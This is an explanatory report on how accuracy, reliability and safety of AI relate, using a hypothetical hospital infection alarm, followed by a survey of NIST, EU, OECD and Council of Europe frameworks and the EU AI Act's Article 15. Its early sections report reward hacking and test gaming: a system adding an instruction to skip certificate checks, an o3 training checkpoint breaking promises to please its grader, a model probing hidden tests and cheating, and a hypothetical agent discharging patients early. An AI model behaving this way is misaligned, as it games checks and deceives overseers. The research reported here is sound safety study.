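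When a safety score correlates highly with general capability, the property it measures is likely to improve as models do, which is good for users. But the score is then poor evidence of any separate work on safety. Negative correlations, where safety scores fall as capability rises, are more worrying. Accuracy itself adds to the risk of misuse, because correct instructions for making a pathogen are more dangerous than incorrect ones.

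The results cover models available by 2024, many of them small, and reflect how developers trained models at the time. With 26 models, chance could easily produce a correlation of −31%. The weapons benchmark also measures a model's knowledge without testing whether the model would output that knowledge when a user asks for it, and developers can train a knowledgeable model to refuse.

Later evidence is also mixed. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, the newest agents broke the fewest rules. But a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, cites studies in which harmless further training weakened a model's safety behaviour. It also describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which a system rewrote an agent's instructions to improve its test results. Some test tasks involved websites whose security certificates had not been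 issued by a recognised authority, so the system added an instruction to skip certificate checks altogether. Later versions kept that instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after the researchers had replaced the faulty tests with clean ones.

### Reliable pursuit of the wrong aim

Reliability makes an agent more useful, but it also makes the agent more effective at doing the wrong thing. Suppose the hospital asks an agent to free up beds and judges it by how long patients stay. The agent may learn to send patients home too early. If each discharge takes 20 steps, from booking transport to ordering medicines, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes only 12% of these early discharges. At 99% per step, it completes 82%, so more patients go home too early.

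Repetition does not remove errors that come from consistently pursuing the wrong aim, just as averaging readings does not correct the oral thermometer. A second copy of the agent would agree with the first. Every hospital that uses the agent would have the same problem, and its performance would look excellent because stays would be short.

Consistent errors are easier to guard against than unpredictable ones, but only if people recognise them as errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that an agent trained on systematically flawed human feedback will repeat the flaws, and that human reviewers are unlikely to catch them. Training on people's judgments also rewards work that looks correct, even when it is wrong.

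#### Pleasing the grader

Testing is even less informative if a system behaves well only because it expects a reward. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often automatic, scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever the grader rewards. Testers cannot use good scores to tell which it has learned, because both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

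Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

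The researchers applied the method to two stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training:

| Stage of training | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise nearly as often before it had read any of the documents, so the 9% figure is more revealing. The copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty kept its promise 91% of the time, even though it also believed that the company's leaders preferred a finished task. A tester who saw only that copy might have concluded that the model valued honesty.

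Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the company's leaders, and the method identified the right party each time. They also ran 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. The grader's influence on o3 generally grew during training.

The findings do not describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released, because the tested versions had no safety training. The tests covered only coding tasks, and the researchers could not rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one side. The experiment is good evidence that training for capability can produce this behaviour, but it doesn't show how common the behaviour is in released models. At least one released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows signs of it. In METR's evaluation, which Højmark and colleagues cite, the model tried to extract information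 about hidden tests and had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same software.

#### Random errors on hard tasks

Other research suggests that the failures of advanced AI will be mostly erratic. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) generally gave models each task at least 30 times. They split the models' errors, like those of the thermometers, into squared systematic error (bias²) and squared scatter (variance). "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of the total error, and it ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is random.

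Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was random. This was true even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Compared with smaller Qwen3 models, larger ones had a smaller random share on easy questions and a larger one on the hardest questions, although the latter trend was noisy. The researchers predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

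The random share of a model's error can rise even as its random error falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, and a large model has 0.10 of each. Variance makes up 40% of the small model's error and 50% of the large model's, so the large model is more "incoherent" even though it has half the variance and is more reliable.

A more serious objection to the prediction about goals is that the main tests reveal little about what a model does when its training has rewarded the wrong thing. The tests had known correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that their models' training objectives matched what people wanted on these tasks. They accept that the tests are limited in this way, and expect that where developers specify an objective badly, the difference between it and what people intended could become the main source of error as models improve.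 Højmark and colleagues studied a conflict of this kind.

Varied behaviour can also serve a single aim. The bed-clearing agent might give a different medical reason for each early discharge, so its explanations would look random even though every patient went home too soon. The researchers' choice of which output to measure would determine whether the method classed this as bias or variance.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell but the bias did not. But many actions, such as discharging a patient from hospital, can't be repeated and averaged in this way.

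### Which harms each effect governs

Accuracy does most to prevent harms that follow directly from a system's mistakes, such as crashes and missed diagnoses. It is best to count the harms themselves, as Waymo does with injuries, because better predictions may not change what happens to patients. When a person is supposed to catch the system's mistakes, the important number is how many the person misses. A hospital should measure this again after every upgrade.

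A more accurate model can more effectively help someone who wants to cause harm. The main protections against such misuse are the model's refusals and other safeguards, and capability scores do not measure how well those work. If a model has the wrong aim, greater reliability also makes the resulting harm worse. To find such an aim, developers need tests in which the behaviour that earns a high score differs from the behaviour they want.

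A single upgrade can affect all these risks. A new version of the hospital's agent might make fewer dosing errors, but also make the pharmacist less attentive, give better answers to someone planning a poisoning, and empty beds more efficiently. None of the studies described here measured all these effects in one system, so a drop in the agent's error rate would not be enough to conclude that the hospital had become safer.

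## How trustworthiness frameworks arrange accuracy, reliability and safety

Trustworthiness frameworks give a hospital a list of things to check besides an alarm's error rate. The best-known ones all call for AI that works properly and does no undue harm, but they arrange accuracy, reliability and safety differently. Some make reliability a foundation for safety, some list the two side by side, and some treat safety as one part of reliability. The arrangement can affect how people divide the work, because a property with its own heading is more likely to get its own tests.

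### Where each framework puts the three properties

In version 1.0 of its framework, NIST draws a diagram with "valid and reliable" as the base for five other characteristics: safe, secure and resilient, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair. A vertical box beside them, "accountable and transparent", relates to all the others. Accuracy and robustness belong to the base, although NIST warns that they can conflict with each other. Safety is one of the five characteristics above the base, but robustness also covers part of it, because NIST wants a robust system to minimise potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting.

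The EU's expert group put accuracy, reliability and safety under one heading, "technical robustness and safety". PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety*, a page from an EU-funded data protection project, lists the heading's four parts: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability together with reproducibility. The group links the requirement to preventing harm. It wants developers to minimise unintentional harm and prevent unacceptable harm, which is less strict than preventing all harm.

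The group's guidelines define accuracy as a system's ability to make correct judgements (such as putting information into the right category), predictions, recommendations or decisions. Where some errors are unavoidable, the system should indicate how likely they are. A reliable system "works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations", and an experiment is reproducible if it shows the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions. Engineers would call the first property robustness and the second consistency. Neither definition mentions time, so a supplier could meet both without checking whether its alarm still works after six months.

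The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Its principle on "robustness, security and safety" calls for systems that function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions, without unreasonable risks to safety or security. The principle doesn't name accuracy or reliability, but functioning appropriately is close to what engineers mean by reliability. However, the OECD includes misuse, which a supplier's stated conditions may leave out.

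The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, places accuracy and safety under reliability. Article 12 of its 2024 convention on AI, titled "Reliability", requires the countries that join to take measures, as appropriate, to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs. The article does not define reliability, but the convention's explanatory report lists accuracy, safety, security, robustness and performance as aspects of it.

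*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) uses a similar arrangement. It compares 26 AI ethics guidelines with the documentation that developers publish, and sorts 43 requirements under four principles. One principle is reliability, which it divides into accuracy, safety and security, and auditability.

The ISO/IEC vocabulary has no hierarchy. It gives its fifteen characteristics in alphabetical order, from accountability to usability.

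| Framework | Accuracy | Reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2023 | Part of the "valid and reliable" base | Part of the base; performing as required, without failure | Separate, resting on the base |
| EU expert group, 2019 | One part of "technical robustness and safety" | Another part, with reproducibility; working across inputs and situations | Another part, with the fallback plan |
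| OECD, revised 2024 | Not named | Not named, but systems should "function appropriately" | In the principle's title, with robustness and security |
| Council of Europe, Article 12 | An aspect of reliability | The subject of the article; not defined | An aspect of reliability |
| ISO/IEC, 2022 | One of fifteen characteristics | One of fifteen; performing as required, without failure | One of fifteen |
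| Puhlfürß and colleagues, 2025 | Under reliability | A main principle; working as expected, even with new inputs | Under reliability, with security |

Putting safety under reliability fits badly with Leveson's examples of reliable systems that caused accidents. Puhlfürß and colleagues write that a safe model should act "robust and error-free". By that description, the computer in the English reactor accident would have counted as safe, because it followed its instructions without an error. Their question about safety, how developers protect people from harm, is better because a developer could not answer it just by pointing to a low failure rate.

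### How NIST's arrangement changed

The first draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (March 17, 2022), published about ten months before the final version, sorted the characteristics of trustworthy AI into three classes. Accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience were "technical", meaning that designers and developers control them directly and can measure them by standard methods. Safety was "socio-technical", along with privacy, explainability, interpretability and the management of bias. NIST thought that these depended heavily on human input and that nobody could yet measure them automatically. Fairness, accountability and transparency were "guiding principles".

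The draft also used the words differently. Its definitions are reproduced in a comment document from the Responsible AI Institute (RAII). Reliability meant that a model "consistently generates the same results", within acceptable statistical error, so Alarm B would have been perfectly reliable. Accuracy meant how correctly a model captures a relationship in its training data. A sepsis model that raises its score whenever a doctor orders antibiotics could be accurate in this sense, because the relationship is real, even though the doctor learns nothing new from the score.

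RAII doubted that the division into technical and socio-technical characteristics was useful. When it applied the categories to real uses of AI, it often found it hard to decide which kind of characteristic it was testing. It pointed out that people's design choices also shape the technical characteristics, and worried that separate categories would hide important connections between them. The hospital alarm supports this objection, because whoever sets its threshold also changes its accuracy, which is supposedly a technical characteristic.

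In August 2022 NIST dropped the three classes. According to *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*, an account by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the second draft had seven characteristics and ranked none above the others. "Valid and reliable" was listed first, and validity combined accuracy and robustness. Reliability now had its engineering meaning, so Alarm B no longer counted as reliable. The definition of safety explicitly ruled out causing "physical or psychological harm".

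The final version of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is dated January 26, 2023, according to the project's home page. It kept the seven characteristics but made "valid and reliable" the base and a necessary condition for trustworthiness. It dropped the words about psychological harm from the definition of safety, although "health" in the definition can be read to include mental health. NIST now described every characteristic as socio-technical, which is close to what RAII had argued.

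Version 1.0 is still the latest finished edition, and NIST is collecting comments on a draft of the next one. The illustration published with the draft shows the same four functions as version 1.0: govern, map, measure and manage.

NIST is also working on guidance for particular fields. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from April, sets out plans for a profile, or tailored version, for critical infrastructure. The US government counts health care as critical infrastructure, so the profile could matter to hospitals. Sheh and Stanley want it to cover systems that fail safely and lose performance gradually when conditions worsen. They also want it to reconcile definitions from AI and infrastructure engineering, which might reduce confusion over words such as "reliability".

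### The hospital alarm under the NIST and EU schemes

Suppose the hospital assesses Alarm A under both schemes. For NIST, it would record the alarm's false positive and false negative rates, describe the patients in the test and explain the method. Under "safe", it would document the risks using evidence from past incidents and tell the wards clearly how to use the alarm responsibly. NIST stated in its first draft that the framework is not a checklist and should not be used to certify a system.

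The EU expert group wrote a checklist called the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. According to the European Commission, organisations tried out an early version until December 2019, and the group published the final version in July 2020. Developers and users of AI fill it in themselves. The hospital would have to answer, for example, whether it monitors and documents the alarm's accuracy, and whether it has a procedure for handling low-confidence results.

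Developers' own documentation covers much less than either scheme. Puhlfürß and colleagues examined ten model cards, the information sheets that developers publish with their models. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results, and six contained some assessment of the risks of use. None explained how the developers would keep the model accurate over time. A hospital that read only such a card would learn how the model once performed, but not who would notice if it got worse. The sample is small, and ordinary cards may well be worse, because earlier studies had singled out five of the ten as good examples.

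#### Who sets the threshold

Neither scheme sets a minimum score. In its first draft, NIST left risk thresholds to system owners, organisations, industries, communities or regulators, and added that some systems may be too risky to deploy at all. The final version calls for human judgment about both the measures and the thresholds. For Alarm A, this means the hospital or its supplier sets the minimum score.

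A threshold can be useless if it is set on the wrong measure. Because Alarm B has the higher accuracy, any accuracy threshold that admits Alarm A also admits Alarm B. The hospital needs to set a minimum sensitivity instead. NIST supports this choice by listing false negative rates among the measures to consider, whereas the EU group's definition of accuracy does not distinguish false negatives from false positives.

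The hospital also has to decide when to act once the alarm is in use. In a comment on NIST's first draft, Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade distinguished an indicator of risk from a threshold. If the risk is that a chatbot angers customers, the indicator might be how many of them ask for a human each day, and the threshold might be 20, at which point a manager starts a review.

For Alarm A, the indicator could be the number of missed infections, which averages 40 a month. If the hospital starts a review whenever the number exceeds 45, chance alone will trigger one about every six months. If it raises the threshold to 55, false triggers will be very rare, but a real decline may go unnoticed for some time. For example, if the alarm's sensitivity fell from 80% to 75%, it would miss an average of 50 infections a month, and the number would take about five months on average to exceed 55.

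#### Whether a rare but severe error is caught

Suppose Alarm A also has a rare fault. When the laboratory's computer restarts, the alarm sometimes goes silent for a whole ward of 30 patients. The fault occurs once every five months on average, so a one-month trial has only an 18% chance of including it.

Accuracy figures would not reveal the fault even if it occurred during the trial, because the fault makes the alarm slightly more accurate. With 2% of patients infected, the silence prevents, on average, about half a correct detection and one and a half false alarms.

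NIST tells organisations that measure accuracy and reliability to consider that some failures do more harm than others. Its advice under "safe" is more useful. There it recommends rigorous simulation, tests in the setting of use, real-time monitoring and a way for people to intervene. A tester who simulated the hospital's computers and restarted them repeatedly would have a good chance of finding the fault. NIST gives the highest priority to risks of serious injury or death.

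The fallback plan is the part of the EU scheme most likely to help. If the hospital has to write down what happens when blood results stop arriving, somebody may realise that the alarm goes quiet and arrange for it to call a nurse instead. This fallback would also limit the harm from other faults that interrupt the results, including ones nobody has found.

Both arrangements can lead to mistakes. NIST's separate heading makes it harder to present a good accuracy figure as proof of safety, but the team that measures accuracy may assume that someone else is responsible for safety. The EU's shared heading should encourage one team to consider everything together, but that team may overlook a weak fallback plan if the accuracy figure is impressive. For this fault, where safety sits in the diagram probably matters less than whether anyone restarts the laboratory's computer during a test.

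### Whether trustworthiness requires reliability

NIST puts reliability at the base of its diagram and calls it a necessary condition of trustworthiness, but it also holds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. If so, every characteristic is necessary, including safety, and NIST needs another reason to put reliability at the base.

The claim could mean at least three things: that nothing unreliable can be trustworthy, that reliability helps produce the other properties, or that without reliability, evidence for those properties does not carry over to new cases. A system that often abstains is a useful test of all three readings, because people can reasonably disagree about whether it is reliable.

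A hypothetical version of Alarm A can also report "unsure". Of the 200 infected patients, it sounds for 120, stays silent for 4 and reports "unsure" for 76. Of the 9,800 others, it wrongly sounds for 100, stays silent for 7,776 and reports "unsure" for 1,924. Nurses examine every patient with an "unsure" report, or 2,000 patients a month (about 67 a day).

#### Nothing unreliable can be trustworthy

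Whether the cautious alarm is reliable depends on what the hospital requires. If the hospital requires a verdict on every patient, the alarm fails 2,104 times a month, compared with 530 for Alarm A. If it requires only that the verdicts the alarm gives be correct, the cautious alarm fails 104 times a month. The alarm behaves the same way in both cases, and a nurse who understands what "unsure" means has the same reason to depend on it.

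Engineers judge reliability against a stated requirement, while ISO and IEC define trustworthiness by the expectations of the people concerned. A machine can therefore be unreliable because it fails a requirement in a badly written contract, yet give the nurses no reason to distrust it. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a system that cannot reliably do a particular thing is not trustworthy for that thing, but this is true almost by definition. It also allows a system to be trustworthy in one respect and not in another, like the linen cart that delivers late but never runs into anyone.

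#### Reliability helps bring about the other properties

This is sometimes true. Software that removes patients' names from records protects their privacy only if it works every time. But NIST itself describes systems that are inaccurate yet secure, privacy-enhanced and transparent as undesirable, which suggests that a system can have some of the upper characteristics without a sound base. NIST also notes that techniques for protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse.

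An improvement in reliability can even reduce safety, as with the cautious alarm. Suppose the contract requires a verdict on every patient, and the supplier complies by making the alarm stay silent in uncertain cases. Its failures under the contract drop from 2,104 to 180 a month, but it now misses 80 infected patients instead of 4, because it no longer refers the other 76 to a nurse.

Abstaining is safer only if the nurses find more than about 53% of the infections among the patients they examine. Below that rate, the cautious alarm and the nurses together will miss more infections than Alarm A does alone. The hospital still needs a reliable way to detect the difficult cases, but a nurse can do this instead of the software.

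#### Evidence does not carry over without reliability

The strongest argument for the base is about evidence. A hospital can test an alarm on only some patients, but it wants to know how well the alarm will work for the others. If the alarm's behaviour changes from month to month, last month's evidence that it was safe, or that it worked equally well for old and young patients, is of little use. Ferrario and Hatherley say an update can also make what users have learned from experience out of date without their noticing.

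Frequent abstention can help here. Suppose the cautious alarm reports "unsure" whenever a patient differs too much from those in its tests. An influenza outbreak might then double the number of "unsure" reports, while the remaining verdicts stay about as accurate as before. The hospital could still use its evidence about wrong verdicts during the outbreak, but it would need a new estimate of the nurses' workload. For AI that monitors industrial plants, Sheh and Stanley similarly want operators to watch for changes in the environment that take a system outside its "verified regions of validity".

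But evidence carries over because behaviour is stable, and a stable system can be unreliable. Alarm B fails every infected patient, so its future results can be predicted perfectly from its past record. The erratic version of Alarm A is unpredictable for any one patient, but if its failure rate stays constant, one month's rate is a good guide to the next. This argument therefore supports the "valid" half of NIST's base better than the "reliable" half. For NIST, validity includes good results beyond the conditions in which the system was trained, and a hospital needs this before it can apply old evidence to new patients.

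### Relying on a machine and trusting it

Some philosophers object that a machine cannot be trustworthy, however reliable it is. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from mere reliance on the grounds that trust means depending on someone's goodwill and so can be betrayed. In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

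Mark Ryan applied the distinction to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020). Some theories of trust require the trusted party to have feelings such as goodwill, which AI lacks. Others require that people can hold the trusted party responsible for what it does, which they can't do with an AI system. AI does satisfy theories that treat trust as just a rational expectation about performance, but Ryan argues that this is only reliance. He also worries that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

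A reasonable reply is that the frameworks use "trustworthy" in a technical sense. The ISO/IEC definition requires only that a system meet people's expectations in a verifiable way, which a machine can do. Ferrario and Hatherley interpret European regulation similarly, as using correct functioning in a particular context as a proxy for trustworthiness, and they write mostly about "justified reliance". The EU expert group also applied the word to the processes around a system and to the people involved, who can have goodwill and bear responsibility.

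This reply answers the objection to the definition, but not Ryan's worry about responsibility. The frameworks require evidence, but people most need trust when they cannot check for themselves. A nurse has no practical way to find out whether Alarm A will go silent after the laboratory's computer restarts. If it does, she will be disappointed, but if the supplier knew about the fault and said nothing, the supplier has betrayed her trust. She could not have foreseen that betrayal from any measurement of the alarm's reliability.

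## What the law requires: the EU AI Act and other rules

A hospital that wants to hold a supplier to a voluntary framework must write it into the contract. The EU AI Act will make similar requirements binding on suppliers of high-risk systems. Its accuracy rules are in Article 15, "Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity".

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those for medical devices, machines and toys. Or it can pose a significant risk in a sensitive area listed in Annex III, such as education, employment or law enforcement. Alarm A would very probably come under Annex I, because software that helps diagnose an infection is normally a medical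 device.

### Article 15 clause by clause

The first paragraph requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. Neither it nor the rest of the article gives a number. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, according to a recital reproduced in the accuracy guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025). The level can therefore rise over time. If rival alarms begin to catch 95% of infections, an authority could decide that Alarm A's 80% is no longer enough, even though its performance hasn't changed.

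The second paragraph tells the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. It places no duty on suppliers.

The third paragraph requires suppliers to declare the accuracy level and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. The maker of Alarm B could truthfully declare 98% accuracy, so the rule's usefulness depends heavily on which metrics count as "relevant". Nolte and colleagues read the clause as leaving the choice of metric to the supplier, who should consider the system's purpose and whether one kind of case is rare. Annex IV of the Act also requires the technical documentation to give accuracy both overall and for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used. Alarm A's maker would probably have to record that the alarm catches only half of infections in patients over 70.

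The fourth paragraph, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its environment. Suppliers must take both technical and organisational measures, which can include backup and fail-safe plans. Alarm A's fallback for missing blood results would need both kinds of measure, with software to detect the gap and a nurse to check the ward.

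The same paragraph covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. Suppose a new version of Alarm A retrains itself every month on the hospital's records, and the laboratory tests only patients for whom the alarm sounds. The 40 infected patients it misses then go into the records as healthy. Patients over 70 make up 25% of real infections but only 16% of recorded ones (25 of 160), so the retrained alarm may well miss more of them. The hospital would not see the problem in its records, because the only infections in them are those the alarm caught, and its sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

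The hospital could break this loop by also testing a random sample of patients who do not trigger the alarm. But only 0.4% of those patients are infected, so a sample of 500 would contain about two infections. The article requires suppliers to eliminate or reduce the risk from such loops "as far as possible", but it does not specify how much testing this requires.

The fifth paragraph covers attacks, such as planting false examples in the training data. It requires systems to be "resilient" rather than "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues infer that the law is slightly stricter about accidents than about attacks, perhaps because a supplier has more control over its own faults than over other people's behaviour.

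### Reliability without the word

Article 15 never uses the word "reliability", although the expert group whose guidelines shaped the Act did. The Act still covers most of the engineering definition of reliability in other words. It defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which corresponds to performing "as required". The period of time is the system's lifecycle. The intended purpose includes the conditions of use, and the robustness clause extends the requirement to some conditions the supplier would not have chosen.

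Article 15 requires suppliers to declare an accuracy level but does not mention a failure rate, so the declaration can leave out the "without failure" part of reliability. Alarm A could match its declared 80% accuracy whenever it is running and still crash every Sunday night. The crashes should count against its robustness, but a buyer who reads only the accuracy figure won't learn about them.

Article 9 of the Act addresses safety separately from accuracy. It requires suppliers to run a risk management process, which may leave some risk if that risk is acceptable. The recitals describe accuracy, robustness and other requirements, such as human oversight, as necessary to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but they do not treat a high accuracy score as proof that those risks are low.

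### The new dates

No supplier has to comply with Article 15 yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation dated July 8, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems, which probably include Alarm A.

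The amending regulation also provides for the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements for some products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. If the Commission decides that medical device law gives such protection, the makers of Alarm A might have to meet some of these requirements under that law instead.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. These standards matter because Article 15 leaves so much open.

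### Presumption of conformity and the unfinished standards

A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a supplier that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Suppliers can comply in some other way, but then they have to justify their method. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, a document that contains only guidance and recommendations cannot give this presumption.

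The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The drafters missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2025) then took what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up the work. The first standard, described in CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), covers quality management. It can help a company organise its testing, but it is not the standard for how accurate or robust a product should be.

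A draft European standard, prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", originally covered that subject. In December 2025, AESIA expected it to become the basis for judging both properties. The comment period closed on January 6, 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute. By July, however, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, used the number 18229-2 for a draft on transparency, and its list of major drafts included no part on accuracy or robustness.

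The drafters appear to have split the original document. On August 4, 2026, work began on two new parts, prEN 18229-4 on accuracy and prEN 18229-5 on robustness. DIN still lists 18229-2 under its old title, but the summary below it is about transparency, so the draft dated January 2027 on that page probably is too.

The new parts could easily miss the first legal deadline, December 2, 2027. The part on logging, which is further along, went out for comment in May 2026 and is planned for publication on May 30, 2027. If the accuracy part also needs a year between those two steps, it would have to go out for comment almost immediately to meet the deadline.

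Even a finished standard may not contain a minimum score. The JRC expects that standards cannot set metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants them to explain how suppliers should choose a metric and threshold and show that the choice is appropriate. *Lost in Vagueness*, a paper from November 2025, argues that the planned standards are too general and that robustness has no meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable, against which disturbances and in which surroundings. For Alarm A, the specification might be that sensitivity should stay stable on adult wards when influenza is spreading.

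The two positions are compatible. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes layered standards, with general rules at the top and rules for particular uses below. A general standard could require Alarm A's maker to justify its metric, while a medical one could require that metric to include sensitivity. Without the more specific rules, the test would be chosen by the maker, which knows the product best but has a commercial interest in the result.

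On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to make the drafting of EU standards for AI more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The concern is reasonable because the drafting committees will help decide what "appropriate" means in practice.

### Legal criticisms and what the drafts answer

Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15 leaves several important terms and methods unclear. They wrote before the current drafts, so readers can check how far the drafts clarify those terms and methods.

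The meaning of "lifecycle" in the Act is unclear. It could cover only the period when a system is in use, or its design and development as well. The clearest answer so far is in the draft standard on logging, which supports the wider meaning by defining a life cycle as running from a system's inception to its retirement. However, that definition applies only within the standard, and a court could read the Act differently.

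"Consistent" performance is harder to define. Nolte and colleagues suggest that it might mean low variance in accuracy or another measure over time, but note that some variation is unavoidable and that the law sets no limit on it. Choosing a limit is difficult because chance alone would move Alarm A's measured sensitivity more than five percentage points from its usual 80% in about one month in sixteen. A small hospital with 20 infected patients a month would see much larger swings from the same alarm. A sensible standard would have to consider the number of cases as well as the size of the change.

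The logging draft does not define consistency, but it could supply some evidence of it. It suggests recording events such as changes in prediction accuracy and in sensor readings, for example temperatures in Celsius. Such a log would show when a ward's thermometers switched to Fahrenheit.

The choice of accuracy metric also affects robustness. Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in a model's accuracy between ordinary data and altered data. Nolte and colleagues warn that a supplier could make a system look more robust by choosing a favourable metric. The influenza outbreak that doubles Alarm A's false-alarm rate gives three quite different results:

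| Metric | Ordinary month | Influenza month | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 89.8% | 4.9 |
| Precision | 24.6% | 14.0% | 10.6 |

A supplier that reported only sensitivity could say that influenza had no effect, even though nurses would be answering twice as many false alarms. This problem is unsolved for now, but the planned part on accuracy should address it, since its stated scope includes requirements as well as guidance.

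Another criticism is that Article 15 regulates whole systems, whereas machine learning researchers mostly test models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that suppliers should assess each component separately and then combine the results. This would be better than testing the model alone, but it could miss accidents like the one at the English chemical reactor, where every part worked. Nolte and colleagues recognise that components can depend on one another and ask for a formal description of how to evaluate a complete system. The drafts are written for systems, but they do not yet supply such a method for accuracy and robustness.

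The rule on feedback loops also has a gap, because it covers only systems that keep learning. A fixed system can also change the data it later receives. For example, if doctors give antibiotics as soon as Alarm A sounds, patients' later readings may no longer resemble those in the alarm's training data. Nolte and colleagues think the general duty of accuracy may cover such cases and want the standards to address them.

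They also point out that the Act imposes no robustness duty on the makers of general-purpose models. Even the makers of the most powerful models have to meet only a cybersecurity requirement. If the maker of Alarm A built its next version on a large language model, the alarm's maker would be responsible for robustness under Article 15, but the model's developer would have no matching duty. The alarm's maker would have to obtain test results or warnings of updates through its contract with the developer. A technical standard cannot close this gap, because the gap is in the law itself.

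### Chinese and US rules on truthful content

Article 15 suits a system whose answers someone can check, as a laboratory checks Alarm A's. Chatbots also answer questions people disagree about, so rules about whether their answers are true raise the problem of who decides what is true.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023, and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to take effective measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content. The April 2023 draft required the content itself to be true and accurate, which no chatbot developer could have guaranteed. The final version requires effort rather than a guaranteed result, much like the "reasonable steps" requirement in European data protection law.

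The same article of the measures also bans content such as false and harmful information and anything that incites people to overthrow the state. Providers first judge whether content is banned, but the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies supervise them. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

Technical requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 are more specific. For sensitive uses such as medical information, they treat content as inaccurate if it seriously conflicts with scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. Relying on mainstream understanding has the same weakness as taking the majority view of several labellers, since a correct minority view would count as an error. The requirements also set a numerical threshold, which Article 15 does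 not, by requiring at least 90% of a model's replies to a sample of 1,000 or more test questions to be acceptable. But the questions cover political and other prohibited content as well as accuracy, so a pass doesn't mean that 90% of the model's factual claims are true.

A US executive order of July 2025 set "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" as principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued a memo on writing these principles into contracts. A truth-seeking model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

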